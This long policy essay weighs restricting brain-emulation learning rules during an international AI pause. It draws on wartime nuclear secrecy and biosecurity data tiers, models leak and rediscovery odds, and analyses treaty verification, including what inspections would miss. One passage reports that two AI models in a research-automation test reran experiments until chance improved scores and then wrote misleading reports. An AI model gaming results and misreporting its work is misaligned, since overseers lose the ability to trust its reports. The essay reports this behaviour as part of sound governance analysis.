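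In all these studies, the people who lost access knew roughly what they were missing. If a brain authority kept even the existence of a learning rule secret, outsiders might spend years looking for a rule others had already found.

### A field split in two

A control on learning rules would create a situation closer to that of laser fusion, where part of the field was secret and part was open. Physicists can compress a fuel pellet by firing lasers straight at it or by firing them into a small metal can, where the resulting X-rays compress the pellet. The X-ray method has more in common with a hydrogen bomb. The United States allowed fairly open work on the direct method but kept most of the X-ray method secret until December 1993.

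Weapons laboratories such as Livermore in California could work on both classified and open research. American university physicists without clearances could work only on the open research, and for years the weapons scientists could not discuss much of their best work with them. Physicists in Osaka published their own research on targets that used X-rays, so a student in Japan could read and discuss ideas that an American expert was not allowed to comment on.

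It is hard to say how much this slowed fusion. The open method also progressed slowly, and the formerly secret one was the first to produce more energy than the lasers delivered, at Livermore in 2022. A well-funded laboratory can clearly make progress in secret. The split did more harm to outsiders, who could not check the secret results or combine them with their own.

In emulation research, mapping and recording would be open, while the rules that let a model learn would be secret. Anyone combining the two to build an emulation would need access to both.

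### Why the Manhattan Project succeeded

Secret projects can work very well. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read German military messages for much of the Second World War, and Lockheed built the first U-2 spy plane in about eight months. The Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb within three years of the army taking it over.

The Manhattan Project built on openly published science. Physicists published the discovery of nuclear fission in early 1939, and scientists in several countries repeated the experiments within weeks. By the time secrecy took hold, the main question was whether engineers could make enough uranium or plutonium. Brain emulation has no such foundation, because neuroscientists still don't know how the cortex learns or which biological details a model needs.

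The army could also make up for the inefficiency of secrecy with money and people. It spent about $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed around 130,000 people at the peak. It built plants for several methods of making bomb material because nobody knew which would work. Schons's estimate for the first human emulation is also in the tens of billions of dollars, but nobody has offered that much, and the field has few enough researchers to fit in one large lecture hall.

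Many of the world's best physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, let the scientists there discuss nearly everything with each other, although the army wanted to keep the groups apart. Richard Feynman, who ran a computing group at the laboratory, recalled that its young technicians had solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Other things had changed too, but he thought the explanation made most of the difference.

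The July 1945 test in the New Mexico desert also showed clearly that the bomb worked, whereas an emulation might behave plausibly for months while containing a serious mistake. The wartime scientists had to accept secrecy for only a few years, but a pause might last for decades. Even in those few years, spies passed the plutonium bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

A government could try to recreate these conditions in a single, well-funded emulation laboratory. That laboratory would still need the maps, tools and biological results that hundreds of outside laboratories produce.

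### Which costs come from hiding learning rules alone

Hiding only learning rules would do little to slow the early stages of emulation. Teams could still map brains, record activity and improve their software, which will be most of the work for many years. Secrecy would delay them later, when they tried to make a model that forms memories. That delay might be short if they had access to the rules, but otherwise they would have to rediscover them.

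In the earlier model, where the pause has a constant chance of collapsing, if emulation takes 25 years and the pause's expected length is also 25 years, the chance of finishing before the pause collapses is about 37%. A one-year delay would reduce this to 35%, and a five-year delay to 30%. Nobody has estimated how long secrecy would delay emulation, but one year is a reasonable guess for hiding rules from everyone except approved teams, and five years may be too low for hiding data and tools as well.

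Secrecy might also make the pause last longer. In this simple model, the chance of success depends only on the ratio between the building time and the pause's expected length. A restriction that lengthens the work by a year, or 4%, is worthwhile if it lengthens the expected pause by more than 4%. Hiding a rule that cut training computation a hundredfold could easily do that. Hiding connectomes would have to lengthen the pause by more than five years to make up for a five-year delay. That is hard to believe, because the evidence that connectomes help AI developers is weak.

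Either restriction would make errors harder to catch. A few approved teams might all build the same faulty learning rule into their models, and the outside laboratory most likely to notice the fault would never see the rule. Secrecy caused a more dangerous problem at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Feynman, nobody had told the workers how a chain reaction starts, and a visiting physicist found them storing uranium in a way that might have set one off.

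Hiding data and tools would make errors much more common, because outsiders could no longer check the maps or models. Eon's virtual fly is a mild example, since outsiders at least knew which public parts Eon had used. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said that a random network connected to the same body might also walk. Eon had not published enough detail for anyone to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Its head of engineering partly agreed and said the fly was not a full copy.

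Recruitment would suffer even if only learning rules were secret. A young neuroscientist needs published papers to get a job, and if she studied how connections change, she might never be able to publish her best result. She might choose to study something else, as many companies did after the wartime secrecy orders. Emulation research would then lose people in the area that researchers understand least. If data and tools were secret too, the field would lose most of its volunteers and many of its students, since they could not show anyone their work.

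Foreign collaboration depends mainly on data and tools. The proofreaders in Davao City could correct neuron tracings without knowing anything about cortical learning rules, and a laboratory in Germany could share recordings under the same conditions as now. Keeping only the learning rules secret would mostly affect the smaller number of international teams that study plasticity. Requiring a security clearance for access to the map itself, however, would have excluded most of FlyWire's contributors.

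Delayed treatment is the one harm that might come mostly from hiding learning rules. Doctors won't be able to test drugs on a human emulation for decades, whatever governments decide about secrecy. But a good account of how connections in the cortex change might help with stroke, epilepsy or chronic pain much sooner. If an authority held back the stroke laboratory's equation for ten years, any treatment based on it might be delayed by ten years.

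Some of that loss is avoidable, because a doctor may only need to know when to give a drug or start an exercise, not the full equation. But a company would still find it hard to win approval for a treatment if it could not publish why it expected the treatment to work. This would harm patients even if no AI developer ever tried to use the equation.

Hiding only learning rules would therefore do tolerable harm to emulation, though the harm to medicine would be harder to accept, as long as the restriction stayed narrow. The wartime patent office shows how hard it can be to keep a restriction narrow. Any one of four agencies could have an invention made secret, but all four had to agree before the office released it early. An official at the time described a "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place. An authority overseeing brain research would face the same temptation,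 and once it had hidden a learning rule, it would also have a reason to hide any recordings that could let someone else work out the rule.

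## Deciding who may see restricted findings

Even a strict authority would have to show a withheld learning rule to somebody, because an emulation can't form memories without a learning rule. The narrowest restriction would keep data and tools public and share the rule only with approved emulation teams. A broader one would grade data and findings by danger and let vetted researchers use the riskier ones on secure computers. The broadest would confine all emulation work to a single closed project.

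### Withholding only the learning rules

Suppose a university laboratory records activity in a mouse's cortex while the animal learns a task. This can be quick; *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* analysed early learning that typically took about seven minutes. The laboratory posts its recordings in a public archive, and a postdoctoral researcher fits an equation to them. A student then finds that the equation greatly reduces the compute needed to train a small artificial network, so the laboratory reports it. The authority withholds the paper and sends the equation to a few approved teams, who build it into their emulations.

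The equation could leak before the student's test, while the laboratory still treats it as ordinary neuroscience, or later from any of the approved teams. It could also leak through the emulations. A team that built a mouse-brain emulation capable of learning would normally publish the code, which would contain the equation. The team could instead keep the code private and let outsiders send inputs to the emulation and read its activity. But outsiders could then run millions of experiments without the noise of a living brain, and might find the equation more easily than the laboratory did. An authority that withheld a learning rule would therefore also have to restrict access to any emulation that used it.

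Most other work could continue as now. For example, Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fly connectome, wants to apply the same technology across biology (*Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, The Transmitter, 2026). That project would need no changes under this arrangement.

### Could outsiders work out the rule?

Some outsiders would have good reason to try. Flourish, the company looking for the brain's core algorithm, has backing from Jeff Bezos, according to Deutscher's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) reports that the company promises AI that runs on as much power as a laptop, and that its investors include the venture arm of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google researchers also help make the fly maps, so some of the people who know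 the public data best already work for an AI developer.

Maps of neural connections alone would probably not be enough to identify the brain's learning rule. In *Synaptic clustering emerges from learning and supports covariance discrimination* (2026), a model network learned both where to place its connections and how strong to make them. Its connections formed clusters, as they do in real neurons, although it learned by backpropagation, so someone who saw such clusters in a map could not tell which rule had produced them.

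An AI system has already looked for general principles in public brain maps. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) gave their system measurements of neurons from eight connectomes in five species and asked what the data had in common. The system found that the number of connections per neuron follows a log-normal distribution, in which most neurons have a moderate number and a few have very many. It also suggested that neuron growth is multiplicative rather than additive. Human researchers had already reached the same conclusions in a preprint that the system did not use. A rerun with models trained before the preprint existed reproduced the main numerical results.

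These findings are about how neurons grow, which is far from a learning rule. Kosmos also made mistakes. In three of its reports, experts judged 79% of statements accurate, but only 58% of those that combined data with published work to draw a conclusion. AI has improved a great deal since 2025, however, so these rates are weak evidence of what a current system could do with the same maps.

Recordings made during learning are more revealing because they can contain evidence of a connection changing. Take the error-driven connection from the earlier example, with an input of 1. Suppose outsiders can tell that one update lowered its strength from 0.50 to 0.47 and another lowered it from 0.40 to 0.38. A Hebbian rule would have raised it both times. If they guess that the change equals rate × (target − strength), they have two equations:

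−0.03 = rate × (target − 0.50)

−0.02 = rate × (target − 0.40)

Solving these gives a rate of 0.1 and a target of 0.2, which fully specify the rule. A map made after learning finished would have fitted either rule.

Real recordings show the activity of neurons rather than the strength of their connections, but researchers are getting better at inferring connection strength from activity. *A framework for studying synaptic plasticity with neural spike train data* (2014) proposed a way to estimate changing connection strengths and the constants of a learning rule at the same time. *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks* (Wakhloo and Mizera, 2026) showed that in many kinds of model network, the fast correlations between two neurons' activity reveal the direct connection between them. This method assumes a steady state, so an outsider would have to compare recordings from before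 and after the learning.

An outsider could also search for a learning rule without measuring any connections in a brain. In *Discovering plasticity rules that organize and maintain neural circuits*, a program simulated candidate rules in a model of a songbird's brain circuit, scored the resulting activity and used the scores to generate new candidates. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes an automated search for rules written as equations.

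The main obstacle is that several learning rules may fit the same data. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) cites a paper titled "Indistinguishable network dynamics can emerge from unalike plasticity rules". Better experiments can narrow the choice, and *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022) proposes one kind. But no technology can yet track all of an animal's synapses as it learns, only some of them at a time.

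This obstacle matters less to an AI developer than to a neuroscientist. If ten rules fit the recordings equally well, a developer can try all ten in an artificial network and keep the one that trains it with the least computation, even if the brain uses a different one. Many such tests need little computation. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers used fewer than eight H100s to make about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading language models. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size.

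Withholding only the learning rules would probably work for now, because the public data are too poor to reveal them, but it would work less well as recordings improved. The authority could also give the rules away by accident. If a laboratory posted rich recordings of learning and its paper never appeared, a developer would know to search those recordings.

### Building an emulation without the rule

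If emulations didn't need learning rules, the authority could withhold those rules from everyone. In the 2026 forum post that calls emulation research net harmful, the author considers two ways for emulations to do without learning rules and rejects both.

The first is to copy a brain without trying to understand it. A team would scan everything, run the copy, and publish nothing if it failed. The author doubts that any practical team could stick to copying. Such a team would also be developing tools that an AI developer could use to copy a piece of cortex. Its staff would take their knowledge of those tools to other jobs, and even a rumour that the tools worked would encourage others to build them.

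Simulating a brain atom by atom would not require understanding how it works, but it would take far more computation than is available. A human brain has about 10²⁶ atoms, and atomic simulations usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. Even at one operation per atom per step, simulating one second would take 10⁴¹ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so running the brain in real time would take about 10²⁶ H100s. A practical copy must therefore leave out almost everything, and Byrnes argues that nobody can decide what to leave out without understanding how the brain works.

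The second way is to reproduce only fast electrical activity and leave the connections fixed. *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity” tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes brain processes as ranging from events shorter than a millisecond to learning over days or years. An electrical model would cover only the fast end of this range, so the post's author expects it to diverge from the original within ten minutes and never form a new concept. On this view, the model is safe only because it lacks the abilities that would make an emulation worth having.

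One commenter on the post was more hopeful, suggesting that a team could run the model for 30 seconds, have it write down its conclusions, and restart it with the notes. An eight-hour working day would take 960 runs. Each run would spend part of its 30 seconds reading the notes, and anything that can't be written down, such as a new skill, would be lost. The post's author asked how this would be better than a current AI model, which can work for much longer.

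I think that objection is right for the final goal, but an electrical model would still be a useful step. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that expert forecasts for human emulation are generally about simulating a brain for a few seconds. A team could do that using public maps, without a secret learning rule, so there is more time to decide who should see such a rule.

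### Grading data by danger

Biologists have proposed a way to restrict data before AI developers can train on them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4, by how much they could help an AI model design dangerous pathogens. BDL-0 covers the vast majority of biological data, which would stay open. BDL-1 includes the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals and plants. BDL-4 includes measurements showing that a changed virus spreads better between people than the natural one.

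Controls would increase with the level. At BDL-1, the data's owner would log every download. At BDL-2, users would have to prove their identity, and at BDL-3 they would need approval for each use. Data at the top two levels would stay in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where researchers run their programs on the data and take away only results that somebody has checked. British health researchers already analyse patient records this way.

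Some evidence suggests this could work for viruses. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models became worse at tasks involving those viruses. Further training on viruses that infect humans then restored some of Evo 2's ability, so leaving data out has an effect only while other people can't get the data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where downloads can't be traced. The proposal would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*.

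Others doubt that anyone can pick out the right 1%. The National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that nobody can identify in advance a few data points whose removal would block risky predictions but still allow related useful ones. It argued that the main option is to leave out large swaths of data. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), favours tiers but says it is an open question how broad they should be.

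A neuroscience version would grade data by how much they reveal about the way connections in the cortex change. It might look like this:

| Level | Data or finding | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wiring maps, cell atlases, recordings without learning, anything about innate drives | Open |
| 1 | Recordings of activity in the cortex during learning | Named users, with a log of downloads |
| 2 | The same recordings with repeated measurements of the connections involved | Approved projects on secure computers |
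| 3 | A rule expected to cut training computation at least threefold, and any model that uses it | Individually vetted people who need it for emulation or medicine |

An authority could test these grades. Engineers could simulate a brain circuit with a known learning rule, produce each kind of data from it, and ask current AI systems to find the rule. If the systems succeeded 2% of the time with activity alone and 60% of the time with measurements of connections, that would justify treating the two differently. The engineers could use rules that are already public, so the test would reveal nothing dangerous. They could repeat the test each year and raise the grades as AI improved.

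Under this arrangement, the laboratory would send its recordings to a secure computer. A vetted analyst would fit the equation there, and a reviewer would release the other results but withhold the equation. Members of an approved emulation team would then use the equation on the same system. The laboratory could still leak the raw recordings before sending them, and everyone who saw the equation could remember it.

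That second problem is much worse for learning rules than for viral data. An hour's recording of 10,000 neurons at 30 measurements a second takes up about 4 gigabytes, so security software could detect someone copying it. The error-driven rule from the earlier example takes fewer than 100 characters. A secure computer can protect recordings that someone might use to work out a rule, but it can do little to protect a simple rule once someone has read it.

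The biology proposal has other features worth copying. Bloomfield and colleagues want objective rules, an independent board, guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. They would cover private companies as well as laboratories with government grants, and would restrict only new data. They would also lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that was causing a serious outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic. Stroke and epilepsy cause harm all the time, so a brain authority could not wait for an emergency before giving medical researchers access. They would need a permanent way to get it, so the table includes them at the highest level.

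Models could be graded too. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiering access to such tools by risk. An emulation with fixed connections could be open to everyone, while one that learned would run only on the secure system. That system would need expensive AI chips, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can comply. By the earlier estimate, a mouse emulation would need only 8 to 33 H100s, so a shared system could handle several.

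### Sealing all emulation work in one project

In a sealed project, the rule would pass between far fewer people. One scientist would record the mouse, a colleague down the corridor would fit the equation, and a third would build it into the emulation. None of them would publish anything until the project ended. The rule could still leak if somebody talked, changed jobs or let a spy into the computers. An outside laboratory could also discover it, since sealing emulation research would not seal the rest of neuroscience.

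The post's author thinks a leakproof emulation project is implausible, because a human emulation would be the most complex thing people had ever built and would take many years. The author compares this to AI safety research, where groups that shared their ideas sped up AI development and groups that kept to themselves were too isolated to solve the problem. A sealed emulation project might likewise either leak or be too isolated to succeed.

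The size of the task supports this. Even the fly brain map took six years, according to the McGovern Institute. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that scanning one human brain would need 1,500 to 4,000 full-time staff at the peak, at least three times as many people as Zanichelli and colleagues count in the whole field. Finishing in three months would take about four times as many staff. In one human sample, experts spent over 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 300 billion hours. AI is quickly reducing that figure, but the project would still need a large staff.

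But most of them, such as technicians who slice tissue, would not need to know the learning rule. Suppose each person who knows the rule has a 0.1% chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If 500 people know it for ten years, the chance of a leak is 99%. If only 50 people know it for ten years, the chance is 39%, and if 50 know it for two years, it is about 10%. The 0.1% is a guess, but the comparison suggests that a project should keep the group small and the secret period short.

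Byrnes suggests that if researchers had complete human connectomes before they understood the cortex, they might need relatively little further work to produce emulations once they did. With very good secrecy and some luck, emulations might then exist for a few years before AI built on the same principles did. This supports the best reply to the post's author, which is that mapping could stay open for decades and a government would keep only the final stage secret. The mapping could start soon, since Schons thinks new methods could map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

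Byrnes is cautious about how much this would achieve, because a connectome leaves out much that an emulation may need, such as which genes are active in each cell. Someone who understood most of the cortex's algorithm could also build an AI system by filling the gaps with ordinary engineering, while an emulation team would have to find out what the brain does, which might take years longer. Still, a small project that starts late is much more plausible than an attempt to hide the entire field from the beginning. It would also avoid most of the harm from secrecy during the years when the field depends most on sharing.

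### A national secret in an international pause

All three arrangements have a further problem if one country runs them alone, because a pause would depend on trust between countries. If the United States classified a learning rule under its national secrecy laws, only its own cleared scientists would know it, and China would have to take America's word that nobody was using it to train AI.

A secret learning rule could give a country a very large advantage. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations to train with existing methods, and a country has hidden 1,600 H100s. Training would take about 20 years, which gives inspectors plenty of time to find the chips. A secret rule that cut computation tenfold would reduce this to two years, and a hundredfold cut to about ten weeks. China would not know which of these times applied, so it might plan for the worst.

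A national emulation laboratory would also look much like a secret AI project, since both would put neuroscientists and AI engineers in guarded buildings with many chips. Scher lists covert state projects among the main threats to a research ban. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, inspectors would check the code on large clusters for new training methods. A human emulation would need thousands of chips, so its code would be checked too. The United States would have to either show inspectors the learning rule or keep them out of the building. If it kept them out, the building could be used to hide a real violation of the treaty.

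Automated checking might help. Scher describes AI tools that could read a developer's code and report only whether it broke the rules. But both countries would have to trust such a tool, and it would have to distinguish a permitted emulation from a forbidden training run that used the same learning rule.

National secrecy would also make cheating harder to report. Scher expects whistleblowing to be one of the best ways to find secret projects, and suggests rewards for whistleblowers and asylum for their families. But under a secrecy law modelled on the one for Restricted Data, an American scientist who showed international inspectors how her laboratory was misusing a learning rule could go to prison for revealing the rule. Any national secrecy law would need an explicit exception for reports to the treaty's inspectors.

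The obvious alternative is joint custody. Each country would report restricted findings to a shared body, and scientists from several countries would study them together and use them in a joint emulation project. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) notes that the UN Secretary-General supported an AI organisation similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency mainly tracks nuclear material, whereas this body would have to protect secrets that any of its staff could memorise and take home.

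Secrets shared between countries can leak, as gas centrifuge designs did in the 1970s. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop the centrifuges together and share the secret designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was a junior employee of a Dutch subcontractor, which had him translate some of the German documents. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bomb. This happened even though the three partners were allies with similar security rules, and the United States and China would trust each other far less.

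Joint custody would also make cheating easier for both countries. Chinese and American scientists on the joint staff could tell their governments about a hundredfold rule. Neither country would have an advantage, but each would know that the other could turn a hidden cluster into a dangerous system in ten weeks. Inspectors would have to find about 99% of the 1,600 hidden chips, leaving no more than 16, to restore the original margin of 20 years. The shared body could recommend tighter chip limits without giving its reason, though developers might guess it.

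Countries outside the leadership would have their own complaint, since a German laboratory that discovered a rule, for example, would have to hand it to a body in which the United States and China each had a veto. The laboratory would probably be more willing to do so if German scientists could join the emulation project and German doctors could use the rule. But each country given this access would mean more people who knew the rule and another government that might want to use it.

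Joint custody still seems better than national secrecy for any finding that would make AI much cheaper to train, because the pause could end if only one country had that advantage. Joint custody would do less for small findings, which could stay with national authorities if those authorities told the shared body how many they held and roughly how large each effect was. The hundredfold rule itself would be the hardest finding to get a government to share, because a government that discovered it would gain most by keeping quiet, and its rivals could not easily prove that it had anything to report.

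## Detecting leaks and rediscovery, and deciding when to release

A restricted finding stays secret only until somebody leaks it or another group discovers it independently. An authority should decide whether to withhold a finding, and for how long, based on how soon either is likely to happen.

### How long secrecy delays a finding

Suppose *n* groups not bound by the restrictions are looking for the same learning rule, and each has a chance *r* of finding it in any year. If the groups work independently and *r* stays small and constant, the first of them will take about 1/(*n* × *r*) years on average to find it.

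| Groups | Chance each per year | Expected delay | Even chance of rediscovery by | Chance it is still secret after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2 years | 1.4 years | 8% |
| 2 | 5% | 10 years | 6.9 years | 61% |

The expected delay is longer than the typical one, because a few very long waits raise the average.

Research groups share data and methods, so their chances of finding the rule are not independent. Suppose ten groups all use the same public recordings, and nobody knows whether those recordings contain enough information to reveal the rule. If they do, each group has a 10% chance a year of finding it, and if they don't, no group has any chance. If the two cases are equally likely, the average chance is 5%, and the formula gives an expected delay of two years. But the expected delay is one year if the recordings are good enough, and otherwise no group finds the rule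 until better ones appear. A new public dataset could raise every group's chance at once, so an authority should watch for such releases as well as count laboratories.

The original discovery is also evidence that the rule has become easier to find, since whatever helped the first laboratory may be helping others. For example, news of uranium fission reached physicists in January 1939, and by mid-March groups in Paris and at Columbia University had independently shown that fission releases neutrons. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), no other group was doing a similar experiment. The formula gives ten years for two groups at 5%, but either group could have delayed the news by only a few weeks.

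### How physicists withheld their papers

The neutrons mattered because they might split more uranium atoms and start a chain reaction, which could perhaps power a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had worried about this since 1933. When he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, to keep fission work secret, Fermi replied "Nuts!" In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, and said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on a plan. No cable came in the following weeks, so the Paris group published.

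After German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia in March, Szilard and his friends proposed a more detailed scheme. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to accept a majority decision. A group in Washington and two leading British physicists also promised to help.

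Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. His team also needed credit for its discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. A misleading news report had made it look as if the Americans were already publishing. The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy and published too. Joliot's next paper, which estimated that each fission released three to four neutrons, prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

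A single refusal defeated the scheme. A voluntary agreement on brain findings could fail just as easily if a company like Flourish, or a laboratory in a country outside the pause, declined to join.

The physicists succeeded in 1940, when Germany was defeating France and fewer objected. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a review through the National Research Council, a scientific body independent of the government. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official account of the bomb project, describes how it worked. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to a small committee. He then told the editors whether to print them. Participation was voluntary. Breit expected the withheld papers to appear eventually with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Szilard had also suggested extra pay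 for young physicists who gave up publications. Both ideas would suit brain research, where secrecy could otherwise end a young scientist's career.

Withholding one result may have made a large difference. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but a senior colleague persuaded him to withhold it. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The secret lasted because their attempt to rediscover the result failed, and no authority could have counted on that.

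In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published another sensitive result, reporting that uranium struck by neutrons produces neptunium, the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, although Louis Turner at Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper predicting the later steps. A neuroscientist studying stroke could likewise publish a learning rule without seeing its relevance to AI, and neither she nor her editor would think of sending the paper for review.

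### What Flerov noticed

Secrecy can also reveal that there is something to hide. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and a colleague published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. This important paper drew no comment, according to the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books. Flerov later found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history, he correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

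It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. He authorised new nuclear research that September, but spies were also reporting on the British and American work, and the Wilson Center Digital Archive attributes the decision to both the scientists and the intelligence reports. Even so, Flerov had discovered a closely guarded wartime project by reading journals.

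The gap was easy to see because it covered a whole field. According to Smyth, war work eventually absorbed so many American physicists that hardly any papers were left for Breit's committee to review. A narrower restriction would be harder to notice. If a laboratory publishes an average of six papers a year at random times, nobody will notice one missing paper, but the probability of it publishing nothing for a year by chance is only about 0.25%. A brain authority should therefore withhold as little as possible and encourage laboratories to keep publishing everything else.

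### Could existing AI systems find the rule?

A pause would stop people from training more powerful AI systems, but they would still have the existing ones. If those systems are good at rediscovering what an authority withholds, they could considerably shorten the delay gained by withholding it.

The best evidence that a secret discovery might soon be rediscovered comes from theoretical computer science. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. An OpenAI model independently proved a similar result at about the same time. Either company would have gained very little time by keeping its proof secret.

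AI systems have also repeated each other's discoveries. After an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that had been open since 1946, Anthropic's Claude Mythos also solved the problem, often by a different route, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*.

Results on training methods are much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that resembles rediscovery of a withheld finding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, then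 wrote misleading reports. Two newer models could not match the human method's results, even though they had probably seen the paper during training.

The difference probably depends largely on how easily results can be checked. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, so a model can discard failed attempts and keep trying. A training method has to be tested in experiments, which take time and give noisy results. A cortical learning rule would be somewhere in between. An AI developer could test many candidates on small networks with little compute, but would not know which of them would work on large ones.

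Epoch's test may also soon be out of date. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable introduced new ideas in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, while slightly older models mostly adjusted an existing method. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. A pause that began a year later would leave people with better tools for rediscovery. However, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* suggests that the need for real-world data could slow progress even if models gain the creativity and judgement they now lack. If finding the brain's learning rule depends on measurements that nobody has made, a better model may not help much.

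If AI tripled each group's yearly chance from 5% to 15%, the expected delay would fall from two years to eight months with ten groups, and from ten years to just over three with two groups. The tripling is a guess, but an authority could replace it with a measurement. Before withholding a rule, it could run current AI systems on secure computers, give them the public data, and ask them to find the rule 100 times. If three attempts succeeded, an outsider making 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so secrecy would achieve little. The outsider, unlike the authority, would still have to work out which answer was right. If every attempt failed, the authority would have better grounds for withholding the rule and could repeat the test each year.

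### What Article IX could catch

Under a pause, inspectors would also need to detect leaks and secret attempts to use a finding. Article VIII of the MIRI draft defines the restricted research, and Article IX describes how governments would check that nobody was doing it. Each country would run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries and share the reports with the treaty's technical body. That body could arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, monitor where researchers worked, and place auditors from both countries in high-risk organisations.

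The draft doesn't apply these measures to brain findings specifically, but they could catch different signs of a leak:

| Measure | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reporting | An accidental discovery, or a second group finding the same rule | People who do not recognise the rule or want to keep it |
| Interviews | A researcher who knows an unpublished result or cannot explain a year's work | Good liars, and anyone not on the list |
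| Employment monitoring | A member of an approved emulation team moving to an AI company | A private conversation or an evening project |
| Embedded auditors | An unapproved learning rule in the code, or unusually efficient training | Work done anywhere else |

Secure reporting seems the most useful for brain research, because most people who came across a learning rule would not want to break the law. It would also help the authority estimate the rate of rediscovery. If two laboratories reported the same rule within a year, others could probably find it too. In interviews, an official who asks whether anyone has tried a particular rule may reveal it, so interviewers should ask general questions, and most of them should not know the rule.

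Scher and colleagues concede that some secret efforts might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware. Training the larger fly-inspired network described earlier took about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A home computer with a tenth of an H100's capacity could do that in about 14 hours and would use too little power to attract attention.

Interviews would also be unlikely to expose such a small project. Suppose officials interview a tenth of the relevant scientists each year, and each interview with someone who is hiding a project has a one in four chance of exposing it. A three-person project would have about a 7% chance of exposure in a year, compared with 92% for a 100-person project. Article IX would therefore work much better once somebody tried to turn a leaked rule into a powerful AI system, which would usually take more staff and chips.

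Article X adds anonymous reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and inspections of suspected sites. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Someone could also finish a small experiment on a home computer before inspectors arrived.

If the rule appeared outside the approved teams, the authority would need to know whether it had leaked or been discovered independently. The authority could give each team a version with slightly different constants that worked equally well, so that a leaked copy might be traced to its source. Anyone who rewrote the rule could remove this mark, but dated laboratory records might still show that a group had found the rule on its own. A leak would be a reason to investigate a team. If the discovery was independent,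 more would probably follow, and the rule might not stay secret much longer.

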